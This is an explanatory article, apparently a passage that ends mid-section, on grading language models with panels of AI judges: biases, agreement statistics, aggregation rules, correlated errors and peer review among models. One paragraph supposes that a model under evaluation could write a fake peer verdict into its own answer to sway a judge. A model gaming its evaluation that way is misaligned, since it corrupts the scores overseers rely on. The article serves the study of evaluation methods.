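# Evaluating language models with several judges: panels, peer review, and the trust judges place in one another

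## Why models are graded by several judges, and what that asks of each judge

In the evaluation of language models, a judge is a language model that grades answers written by another model. Developers use judges because most of what people want from a chatbot has no answer key. A program can check a multiple-choice letter or run code against tests, but it can't tell whether advice is sound or a summary is faithful, and people who can tell are slow and expensive. A panel is a group of judges whose judgements on the same item are combined into one result.

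Using a language model to judge chatbots' answers took hold in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had six chatbots answer the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench and asked GPT-4 which answers were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes and the experts agreed with each other on 81%, so GPT-4 seemed usable in place of a human judge.

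### What a judge receives and returns

The basic prompt contains a task, an answer and a rubric, which is a description of what each grade means. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, give their judges a question, the answer to grade and an instruction to reply with only a whole number from 1 to 5. On their rubric, a 1 is a clear falsehood or misconception, a 3 mixes correct and incorrect content, and a 5 is fully truthful. The rubric also includes an instruction to ignore style, length and tone.

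Many prompts include a reference answer, a correct answer prepared beforehand, so the judge only has to recognise whether two texts agree on a fact rather than know the fact itself. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) write the common set-ups as functions of their inputs: J(a) for a judge that scores one answer on its own, J(a, r) for one that also sees a reference r, and J(a, b) for one that picks the better of two answers. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge is replaced.

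A judge returns a score, a label or a preference. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of a public leaderboard, has examples of the last two. On its test of factual knowledge, the judge labels each answer correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. On a test about long documents, the judge gets the task, the answer and a single criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. The judge isn't told which model wrote the answer and doesn't get the document, so the criterion has to include the facts needed to check the answer. On simulated office work, a judge compares two submissions and returns a preference or a tie.

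### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards are the most visible use of judges' grades. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages nine tests. Language-model judges grade all or part of five of them, and those five make up 60% of the index by its published weights.

In training, a judge's verdict can serve as the reward, the number a model is trained to increase. *FairJudge* (2026) describes judging as a practical method for preference-based alignment as well as evaluation, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) cites several recent works on reinforcement learning against rubrics. A judge's quirk matters more in training than on a leaderboard because the model can learn it.

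Content filters need a judge that applies a written policy to text. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests such judges on a base policy and on stricter and more lenient variants.

Judges' verdicts also inform decisions about releasing models. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as the company's most aligned so far on an "automated behavioral audit". One of Anthropic's system cards lists this audit as part of the primary behavioural evidence on alignment. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of third-party notes, an investigator model draws the tested model into simulated scenarios (2,300 sessions, from about 1,150 handwritten descriptions), and a separate judge model scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions.

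### Why one judge is not enough

Zheng and colleagues already ran into the three best-known biases:

- Position: when they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept to its verdict in only 65% of cases, and the two weaker judges in fewer than half.
- Length: padding an answer with a reworded copy of its own list won over GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 8.7%.
- Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models: GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, though on too little data to settle the matter.

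Those judges are long out of date, so their percentages should not be applied to current ones, but the structural problem remains. As *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) notes, an evaluation with a single judge inherits that model's biases, and asking the same model again mostly repeats them. Some evaluations therefore use a panel. *Vibe Coding on Trial* accepts database code only when every judge on a committee agrees. Verga and colleagues replaced one large judge with three smaller ones from different companies, partly to dilute self-preference and partly because it cost less.

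Artificial Analysis gives the same reason for its three-judge panels, but it uses the word "panel" loosely. On its office-work test, one of the three judges decides each verdict, and a given rubric check always goes to the same judge. Biases can then average out over the whole test, but not within a single verdict. On another of its tests, three judges vote and the majority decides. Four of the five judged tests in the index, with 45% of the total weight, rely on a single judge from OpenAI.

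The choice of judge may not change results much when answers are easy to judge. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three tests with a newer model, chosen for its strong agreement with human judgement. Most models' scores on the index changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. The same release also changed a fourth test, so the new judge may not account for all of these changes. At least two of the three tests have a known correct answer, which makes judging easier.

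### Reliability and validity

Judges can be reliable, meaning that they agree with one another, without being valid, meaning that their grades are right. For example, three judges that all repeat the same popular myth will give the same wrong grade.

The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict, and it can be surprisingly low. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) has three open-weight judges label model responses on safety and other benchmarks, and reports the majority verdict. All three judges agreed on about 22% of some 280,000 responses, and any two agreed on between 36% and 53%.

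Percentage agreement is hard to interpret without knowing what luck would produce. Suppose two judges each pass 90% of all answers, at random. They will still agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

so a kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. If our two judges agree on 85% of items, their kappa is only about 0.17. Verga and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as moderate and above 0.8 as strong, and add that opinions vary.

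The MT-Bench figure of 85% also shrinks when corrected for chance. It leaves out ties, so two random judges would agree half the time. Counting ties and the cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, its agreement with humans is 66%, against 33% for random judges. Correcting for chance turns these two agreement rates into roughly 0.70 and 0.49. Although 85% makes the agreement sound stronger than it is, the original comparison still holds, because humans agree with each other slightly less on both measures.

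Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, can be computed when some grades are missing, and can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Guerra and colleagues found an alpha of 0.235 among four small open-weight judges rating the same answers to factual questions with known answers. That is poor agreement, even though one would expect judges to differ least on such questions.

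High agreement among judges can also mislead. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items from six benchmarks. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 when raters give identical scores. On a 0–5 scale, the judges reached 0.944 across all the items, but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on a set of summaries, where the students reached 0.899 and 0.930. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion". Items with clear-cut answers, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing, had raised the overall figure.

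Their results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, bear more directly on validity. The judges' reliability among themselves was 0.820, but their average score agreed with the students' average at 0.565. The two numbers come from slightly different versions of the coefficient, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the panel was fairly consistent, but its grades differed from the students'.

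None of these measures can establish validity when all the raters are judges of unknown quality. Establishing it requires comparing the judges with something trustworthy, such as careful human ratings or known-answer items, whose correct grade somebody has established independently of the judges. *JudgeBench* (2024) was an early test of this sort, and a GPT-4o judge scored 56.57% on it overall, where guessing between two answers would score about 50%. Guerra and colleagues gave their small judges known-correct and known-wrong answers to grade. Without a reference answer, the judges gave the correct ones a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time. With one, they did so 97.5% of the time, and the average gap between the scores for correct and wrong answers rose from 1.59 to 3.30 points. Judges like these can compare texts well enough, but they often don't know the correct answer.

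### What judges see of one another

Systems with several judges differ mainly in what each judge sees of the others. In an example from Guerra and colleagues, the question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the answer to be graded is that you will develop arthritis. That is a myth, so the answer deserves a 1 on their rubric. Three imaginary judges, A, B and C, would give it 1, 2 and 4 if each graded it alone.

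In the simplest design, the judges work separately. Each reads the question, the answer and the rubric, and returns a score. This is a blind judgement, which a judge makes without seeing any peer judgement. A peer judgement is any score, verdict or statement attributed to another judge on the same item. A program then applies an aggregation rule to combine the three scores into one. Here the median is 2 and the mean is 2.33. If a 4 counts as a pass, the majority still fails the answer, so C's mistake doesn't change the verdict.

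In peer review, the models being graded also act as judges. Suppose all three models have answered the knuckle question, and C gave the arthritis answer. A and B grade C's answer, and C grades theirs, which both contradict its own. C may then reconsider its answer, or it may mistakenly mark both of theirs down as wrong.

Judges that discuss a case read each other's arguments and then score again. Judge A writes that the crack comes from gas in the joint fluid and wears nothing down. Judge C replies that years of strain must damage the cartilage. The discussion is meant to bring C's score down to a 1, but B may just as easily go up to a 3 because C's argument sounded plausible.

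The remaining option is to show a judge the verdicts of other judges. A meta-judge might see that A gave 1, B gave 2 and C gave 4, perhaps with a line of reasoning from each, and then issue the final grade. Or an ordinary judge, B, might be told before grading an answer that another judge gave it a 4. B's grade is then an informed judgement, but it is open to anchoring, meaning that it may move closer to the 4 than the reliability of that grade warrants.

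Real systems mix these designs. For instance, judges may vote blind first and discuss only the cases where their votes differ. Guerra and colleagues compare the choice to one in clinical trials, where the people who assess patients often don't know who received which treatment, so that their expectations don't influence the assessment. Because the rest of the conversation may contain something useful, they suggest that a judge could rate the answer blind first, then read the added context and report whether it changes the rating.

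### What each judge has to take on trust

Combining judges, or letting one learn from another, makes sense only under certain assumptions about the others.

One requirement is that the judges are competent at this kind of item. If B and C both believe the arthritis myth, they outvote A, and in a discussion A has to argue against two confident judges. A panel that grades summaries well may grade chemistry badly, and a reader can't tell from a score of 4 alone whether the judge who gave it was competent at that kind of item.

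A judge that relies on other judges also needs their errors to be independent of its own. If judges B and C have picked up the same myth from similar training data, C's agreement looks like confirmation but gives B almost no new evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, raises this worry about a real safety assessment. The evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they assessed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. According to the post, this shows that some verdicts were more confident than the methods allowed, but not that the model is unsafe.

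The last assumption is that a quoted judgement really came from the judge it is attributed to. This is hardly in doubt in a plain vote, because the program collects each score directly from the model that gave it. But a judge that reads "C gave this a 4" in its prompt can't tell from those words whether C gave that score, a faulty script copied it from a different item, or the model under evaluation wrote it into its own answer. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, the prompt told the judges that "several people discussed this question" and quoted six of them by name. The researchers had made up all six, and the prompt gave the judges no way to find out.

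## Panels in which judges vote separately

When judges vote separately, it is clear where each score came from, but it still matters whether the judges are competent and whether they make the same mistakes. Panel designers have mostly tried to avoid shared mistakes by picking judges from different companies, but measurements from 2026 suggest that this helps less than hoped.

### The panel of 2024

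Verga and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Cohere, called their design a Panel of LLM evaluators, or PoLL. Its three members were Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all fairly cheap even then. For factual questions, the judges marked each answer "correct" or "incorrect" and the majority decided. For open-ended chat, they rated responses on a five-point scale, and the panel's score was the mean, because three judges often produce no majority on such a scale.

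The tests covered six datasets. Three contained questions that a model can answer after one search (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), and two contained questions that require several searches (Bamboogle, and HotpotQA again). The last contained 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on the answers of anonymous chatbots. Cohere's annotators graded the factual answers by hand, and Chatbot Arena's public ranking served as the ground truth for the chat prompts.

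The panel agreed with the human annotators more closely than GPT-4, the usual judge at the time. Its kappa with them was 0.763 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. On TriviaQA the figures were 0.906 and 0.841, and on HotpotQA 0.867 and 0.830. The panel's ranking of chatbots was also closer to the public ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.778, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4. At the prices of the day, running all three judges cost seven to eight times less than running GPT-4.

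Some of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using outside knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with a reference, so they added an instruction not to overthink to the prompt. GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of the gap with the panel.

The panel's lead over its own members was also tiny. Haiku alone reached 0.749 on Natural Questions and 0.873 on HotpotQA, where it beat the panel, and Command R alone reached 0.902 on TriviaQA. The better argument for the panel is that it was close to the best member on every dataset, while the best member changed from one dataset to the next. This helps someone who doesn't know in advance which judge suits a new task. The panel's errors also varied less across the models it judged. On questions that needed several searches, the differences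 between its accuracy figures and the human ones had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

These models are obsolete, but people still use the design. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had three judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score diagnoses for patients at a South African hospital against the conclusions of specialist doctors. The panel produced over 10,000 evaluations, far more than the specialists could have completed.

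### Choosing an aggregation rule

Suppose five judges score an answer 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1, and the passing score is 4. Whether the answer passes depends on the rule for combining the scores.

| Rule | Result | What the 1 does |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.6 | Pulls the result down from 4.25 |
| Median | 4 | Nothing |
| Majority | Pass, by four votes to one | Nothing |
| Unanimity | Fail | Decides the verdict |

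The best rule depends on why the fifth judge gave a 1. If its reply was garbled and the program recorded the lowest score by default, the median and the majority correctly ignore that score. But if the fifth judge was the only one to notice an invented citation, they ignore the only correct score. The mean is a compromise that is slightly wrong in both cases. A unanimity rule counts every objection in case it identifies a real error.

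Requiring a unanimous vote makes sense when accepting a bad answer does much more harm than rejecting a good one. *Vibe Coding on Trial* tests this rule on database queries, where a wrong query can run without an error and return the wrong numbers, while a rejected query only goes to a human reviewer. Six open-weight models each wrote a query for each of 82 requests, which gave 492 candidates. The researchers checked each candidate by running it on ten databases filled with different data and comparing the results with those of a human-written query. The same six models then judged the candidates in every possible committee of one to six members.

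Single judges filtered queries poorly. Some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best single judges accepted correct queries at a rate just under 40 percentage points higher than wrong ones. The best pairs and trios did slightly better, and committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones.

When every judge has a veto, adding a judge can never raise the acceptance rate for either correct or wrong queries. Whether it lowers the rate more for wrong queries than for correct ones depends on whether the judges miss different errors. If five judges each accept 60% of wrong queries independently, all five will accept only about 8% of them (0.6 to the fifth power). If they all miss the same errors, the committee will still accept 60%.

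*Vibe Coding on Trial* also argues that a majority can amplify a bias its members share, but it doesn't test majority voting, so it can't show that unanimity does better. Most of the six models wrote correct queries for almost every request, so the acceptance rates for wrong queries are based on few cases.

### Protecting the result from a broken judge

A single absurd score can move the mean by any amount. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a workshop paper from Amazon Web Services, proposes using the geometric median instead. In the paper's main experiments, each judge rates an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, so each judge's scores form a point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. With only one attribute, it is the ordinary median.

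When judges score several attributes, the geometric median can discount an unusual combination of scores. Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 on each of two attributes, on a scale from 0 to 5, and a broken judge gives it 0 and 5. Each score is possible on its own, but the pair is far from the other judges' pairs, so it gets little weight.

The paper's main theoretical claim is that the mean has "unbounded bias" as soon as any judge is sometimes corrupted, however many judges there are. Write αᵢ for how often judge i fails, μᵢ for the average score it gives when it fails, and y for the true score. The mean of N judges is then off by

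bias = (1/N) Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y)

The bias can't grow without limit on a bounded scale. On a 1–5 scale, μᵢ and y are at most 4 points apart, so if one judge in five fails every time, the mean is off by at most 4/5, or 0.8 points. In the example above, the mean stays between 3.6 and 4.4 whatever score the fifth judge gives. Acharya and colleagues get an unbounded bias because they define true scores on a bounded scale but allow a corrupted score to be any number. That could happen if a judge replied "400" and the program accepted it. Checking that each score is on the scale would prevent this.

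The paper's most striking result comes from the same assumption. In one test, the researchers replaced some of the judges' scores, which ran from 0 to 4, with numbers drawn from far outside that scale. With 40% of scores corrupted, the typical error was about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. Even the smaller error is larger than any that valid scores could produce.

A test with valid scores is more informative about real panels. The researchers replaced 30% of the judges' ratings with random mixtures of the lowest and highest scores. On a panel of three small models, the geometric median had a typical error of 1.18, about 19% lower than the mean's 1.45. Without corruption, using the geometric median instead of the mean raised the error only slightly, by a median of 0.9% and a maximum of 6.4%. When the added errors were just random noise around the true score, the mean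 did slightly better.

Real failures were mostly rare and easy to spot. On average across the judges, the program couldn't read 0.59% of replies on one dataset and 3.38% on another, though the smallest judge failed on a third of the items in the second dataset. The program recorded these replies as zeros. Treating them as missing instead would solve this problem under any aggregation rule.

Medians are still a sensible default when a judge may occasionally produce nonsense, but they only protect against a minority of faulty judges. In a panel of three, the geometric median can tolerate one corrupted judge but not two. If most of the judges overrate long answers, the median will overrate them too.

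### Condorcet's theorem and a panel that does worse than its best judge

The hope that many judges will do better than one goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Take a yes-or-no question and an odd number k of judges. Each judge is right with probability p, and they vote independently. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(k, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ, summed over every m greater than k/2

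where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose which m judges are right. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the panel grows. For judges who are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three judges, 83.7% with five and 90.1% with nine. If p is below one half, adding judges makes the majority worse.

Judges are independent here if, once we know the correct verdict, learning that judge A got it wrong doesn't change how likely judge B is to have got it wrong too. Good judges can be independent and still agree often, because they are usually right.

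In the following example, that condition fails. Three judges each answer pass or fail, and the majority decides. Judges A and B are each right 75% of the time, and they agree on 95% of items. Judge C is right 90% of the time, independently of both.

A and B disagree on 5% of items, and exactly one of them is right each time. Since they are equally accurate, each is the right one on 2.5% of items. That leaves 72.5% of items where both are right and 22.5% where both are wrong. When they agree, C can't change the result. When they disagree, C has the deciding vote and is right 90% of the time. The majority is therefore right on

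0.725 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.77

or 77% of items. C alone would have been right on 90%.

The shared errors account for the whole loss. If A and B had made independent errors, both would have been right on 56.25% of items and they would have disagreed on 37.5%, so the majority would have been right on 0.5625 + 0.375 × 0.9 = 0.90 of items, the same as C alone. In this example, adding the two weaker judges to C doesn't improve accuracy even when their errors are independent, and it lowers accuracy by 13 points when they are near-copies of each other.

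### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes puts a figure on this kind of overlap. It is the number of independent judges who would carry as much information as the actual panel. Record each judge's error on an item as 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose these errors all have the same variance σ², and let r be their average correlation between pairs of judges. The average error of k judges then has the variance

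(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] = σ²[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

The first term in the brackets is each judge's own variance, and the second comes from the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of judges. With n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Every judge counts as a full vote when r = 0, and the whole panel counts as one vote when r = 1. Between those values, the number of effective votes can't exceed 1/r, however many judges join. The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers.

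The formula measures how much averaging reduces noise, not how good the judges are. In the example with A, B and C, the errors of A and B have a correlation of about 0.87 and the other two pairs have none, so the average correlation is 0.29. The panel therefore has 1.9 effective votes, but it still does worse than C alone.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a preprint from Apple, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine judges from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025.

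Most of the test items came from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each item. In two of its datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and says whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally between low, medium and high disagreement among the labellers, and counted the most common human label as correct. Another 1,000 items came from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers and the benchmark specifies the right choice.

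On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would be if the same judges erred independently. In the simulation, the judges' accuracy varied by label and by how much the humans disagreed.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
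|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the majority vote on three datasets and practically tied with it on the fourth. Kohli chose that judge by its results on the same items, which slightly favours it in the comparison, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.5 points on 1,000 items. In practice, finding the best judge requires items with known answers, so Kohli's finding doesn't contradict Verga and colleagues, whose panel was a safe choice for people without such items.

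Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they appeared. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. The 9.1% error rate is hundreds of times higher than the roughly 0.02% that Kohli estimates for nine independent judges who all agree. Unanimity is still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other items, but a committee that uses it as a safety check will miss some errors that all its judges share.

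Judges with nothing else in common could still make the same errors on hard or ambiguous items, and this may explain some of the panel's shared errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those came from the third of items on which humans disagreed most. On average, 35% of the human labellers had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings.

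Kohli presents evidence that human disagreement over items explains little of the correlation between judges' errors. When he shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06. On items where at least 80% of the humans agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. It had fewer effective votes on RewardBench, which doesn't take its answers from a divided human vote, than on any of the other datasets. Judges may still share errors because they find the same items hard, since difficulty for a language model may differ from disagreement among people, but the cause makes little difference to someone using the panel.

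Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.437 for the two OpenAI models and 0.435 for the two Llama models, and it averaged 0.389 for pairs from different companies. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies, and the highest was 0.603, between Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each company left 1.93 effective votes. Rewording the prompt or changing the order of the labels made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

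Adding more judges didn't help much either. Panels of three drawn from the nine judges had 1.69 effective votes on average, and panels of five had 1.96. Adding the other four judges raised the number by only 0.22. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro even raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

### Thirty-two newer judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models from ten companies on the same three ChaosNLI datasets. The pool includes much newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, so the results help show whether they make more varied mistakes than older ones. By Kohli's formula, the 32 judges were worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI.

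That is slightly fewer than Kohli found with nine judges. A figure of 1.97 votes implies an average correlation of about 0.49 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 in the older panel. Part of the rise may be due to the larger pool having several models from nearly every company, so it is too early to conclude that models are becoming more alike. But these results give no sign that newer models have solved the problem of correlation between judges.

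Li, Yu and Li also argue that the "two votes" result is limited because Kohli's measure counts each verdict as right or wrong, which discards information when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. The measure treats a judge that picks the second label and a judge that picks the third as equally wrong, though three times as many people chose the second.

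Their alternative measure is how well the panel reproduces the whole split of opinion. If we estimated that 60/30/10 split by asking m people at random, the expected squared error would be (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²)/m, or 0.54/m. If the judges' votes split 90/10/0, their squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. Since 0.54/0.14 is about 3.9, the panel does about as well on this item as four random people. With both quantities averaged over all the items, the 32 judges did as well as 2.30 people on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.44 on AlphaNLI. If further judges resembled the existing ones, adding them without limit would raise these figures to only 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66.

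A different measure captures how varied the judges' departures from human opinion are, whether or not they cancel out. By this measure, the 32 judges were as varied as 4.2 to 6.5 random people. The same panel is therefore equivalent to anywhere from 2 to 6.5 votes, depending on the measure. For a panel that issues pass-or-fail verdicts, the lower figure applies. A judge can also add variety by being wrong in an unusual way, so variety is a poor substitute for accuracy.

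The study's most practical finding is that replacing one or two of the most accurate judges can improve a panel. Li, Yu and Li began with the five or seven most accurate judges on each of four datasets, the fourth of which was about toxic comments and used a somewhat different pool of judges. They then tried every way of replacing one or two of them. In all eight cases, some swap improved both accuracy and variety. Swaps chosen for variety raised the variety measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, while swaps chosen for accuracy raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

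The variety-based swaps replaced judges from the top six in accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. This fits the example with A, B and C, where B adds almost nothing because A is already on the panel. A weaker judge that makes different mistakes can add more than a strong judge that makes the same mistakes as one already there.

Li, Yu and Li chose each new panel as the best of several thousand candidates and tested it on the same items they had used to choose it, so some of the gain in accuracy would probably disappear on new items. The smallest gain, 0.1 points, is a single item out of 1,000.

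### Can better weights make up for shared errors?

Kohli tested three established alternatives to counting votes equally, which seems wasteful when judges differ in quality and overlap. He concluded that the stable ones recover at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and independent judges. The experiments are useful, but he goes too far in arguing that no weighting could raise a panel worth about 2.2 independent votes to three.

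The first method weights each judge's vote by its accuracy. If it works as Kohli describes, it could do little more than break ties on MNLI, where the judges' accuracy ranged from 64.4% to 71.8% and their weights were therefore nearly equal. Five votes at the weakest judge's weight add up to 3.22, and four at the strongest judge's weight add up to only 2.87, so four judges could never outvote five. The method raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%.

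The second, Dawid-Skene, needs no correct answers. It alternates between estimating the right labels and estimating each judge's typical mistakes until the two estimates fit each other. But it assumes that judges' errors are independent, so it tends to treat shared mistakes as evidence that an answer is correct. Its accuracy was 1.3 points below that of a plain majority vote on MNLI and 0.8 points above it on AlphaNLI, the best result of any stable method.

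The third method gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, an idea borrowed from investment theory, where a good portfolio avoids assets that fall together. It beat majority voting on MNLI, SNLI and RewardBench, where it closed 20.6% of the gap, but it lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Kohli leaves it out of the 11% figure because it is unstable.

The effective number of votes describes an equally weighted average, so it doesn't limit what other weights might achieve. In the example with A, B and C, giving all the weight to C raises accuracy from 77% to 90%. In Kohli's own table, giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 41% on RewardBench and 33% on AlphaNLI. The difficulty is knowing which judge is best. When there are no items with known answers, some systems weight each model by the grades its peers give it.

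*CARE* (2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and hidden influences that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers or a certain style. It then tries to separate the two statistically. In its experiments, this was more accurate than majority voting, averaging and two methods that estimate how reliable each judge is. An earlier workshop version, *From Many Voices to One*, reports reducing aggregation error by up to 25.15%.

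Kohli didn't test CARE, but he doubts that such methods can escape the limit he found, because judges from the same company are hardly more alike than judges from different ones. That would be a good objection to a method that only corrects for company ties, but judges from different companies can share the hidden influences that CARE corrects for. If CARE achieved its best reported improvement on Kohli's MNLI panel, the error rate would fall from 28% to 21%, closing about a third of the gap to independent judges. It might not, since that improvement comes from its most favourable case and CARE's tests used other datasets and partly other measures of error.

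Better aggregation doesn't remove the need for an outside check either. If all the judges favor long answers equally, their scores look the same as if long answers were better. CARE can compare the hidden influences it infers with measurable features such as length, and it can add simple programs as extra judges, whose biases are easier to understand. These steps may show that the panel rewards length, but someone still has to decide whether length should affect the scores.

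Human grades are a more direct check. In the hospital study, Bassett and colleagues had specialist doctors make 330 evaluations, mostly of AI diagnoses. They used these evaluations to calibrate the panel by fitting a curve that converts the judges' scores into the scores the doctors would give. This can correct a panel that is too generous overall, which a vote among equally generous judges can't do. But the curve never slopes downwards, so if the judges score a worse diagnosis above a better one, calibration can't reverse the order.

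## Peer review in which models grade each other and earn weight

One way to look for a panel's best judges is peer review, in which the models under evaluation grade each other. In some systems, the grades a model gets from its peers determine how much its own grades count. Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) presented an early version, called peer examination, in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*. They had each model set questions and grade the other models' answers, then combined the results by voting.

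### Who answers and who reviews

*PRE* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation system based on an academic conference. Eleven models, ranging from GPT-4 to an open model with 3 billion parameters, summarised 100 BBC news articles and answered 100 questions with no single correct answer. Any of the eleven that passed an entrance exam also served as reviewers and graded the answers. A program acting as conference chair combined their grades.

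The reviewers graded all eleven models, including themselves. A real conference wouldn't allow this, but leaving out self-grades can also be unfair. Each model would have a slightly different set of reviewers, and a harsh reviewer would benefit from not being graded by itself. PRE does correct for harshness when reviewers give ratings. The chair subtracts each reviewer's average rating and divides by its standard deviation, so a 3 from a harsh reviewer can count for as much as a 4 from a generous one.

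Chu and colleagues also looked for self-preference. For two models i and j, they took the share of cases in which i prefers its own answer to j's, and subtracted the share in which j prefers i's answer too:

PG(i, j) = P_i(i > j) − P_j(i > j)

On the news summaries, this "preference gap" was positive for 14 of 21 pairs of models when reviewers compared two summaries directly, 16 of 21 when they gave scores from 0 to 100, and 12 of 21 when they used a five-point scale. Without bias, about half should be positive, so the five-point result could be chance. GPT-4 had a positive gap with every other model.

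Either self-preference or a difference in skill could produce this pattern. Suppose GPT-4's summaries are better, and a weak reviewer picks between summaries at random. GPT-4 will then choose its own summaries more often than the weak reviewer chooses them, so the gap will be positive even though GPT-4 is right.

Peer review can also pick the best answer to a single question instead of ranking models. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called LLM-PeerReview. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer a question, each model scores all four answers, including its own, and the system returns the answer with the highest mean score. On four benchmarks of trivia, maths and instruction-following, the selected answers scored 67.4 on average, compared with 62.7 for the best single model and 60.5 for Smoothie-Global,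 an existing method that picks answers by their similarity to the others.

Much of the gain depended on having reviewers read three answers at a time, in both orders, so that each answer got six scores from each reviewer. In a smaller test with 200 questions from each benchmark, the selected answers averaged 66.8 with this method and 59.7 when reviewers scored one answer at a time.

### Who gets to be a reviewer

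PRE's entrance exam uses items with known answers. Human annotators compared summaries written by three of the models, and a candidate passed if it agreed with the annotators' preferences more than 60% of the time.

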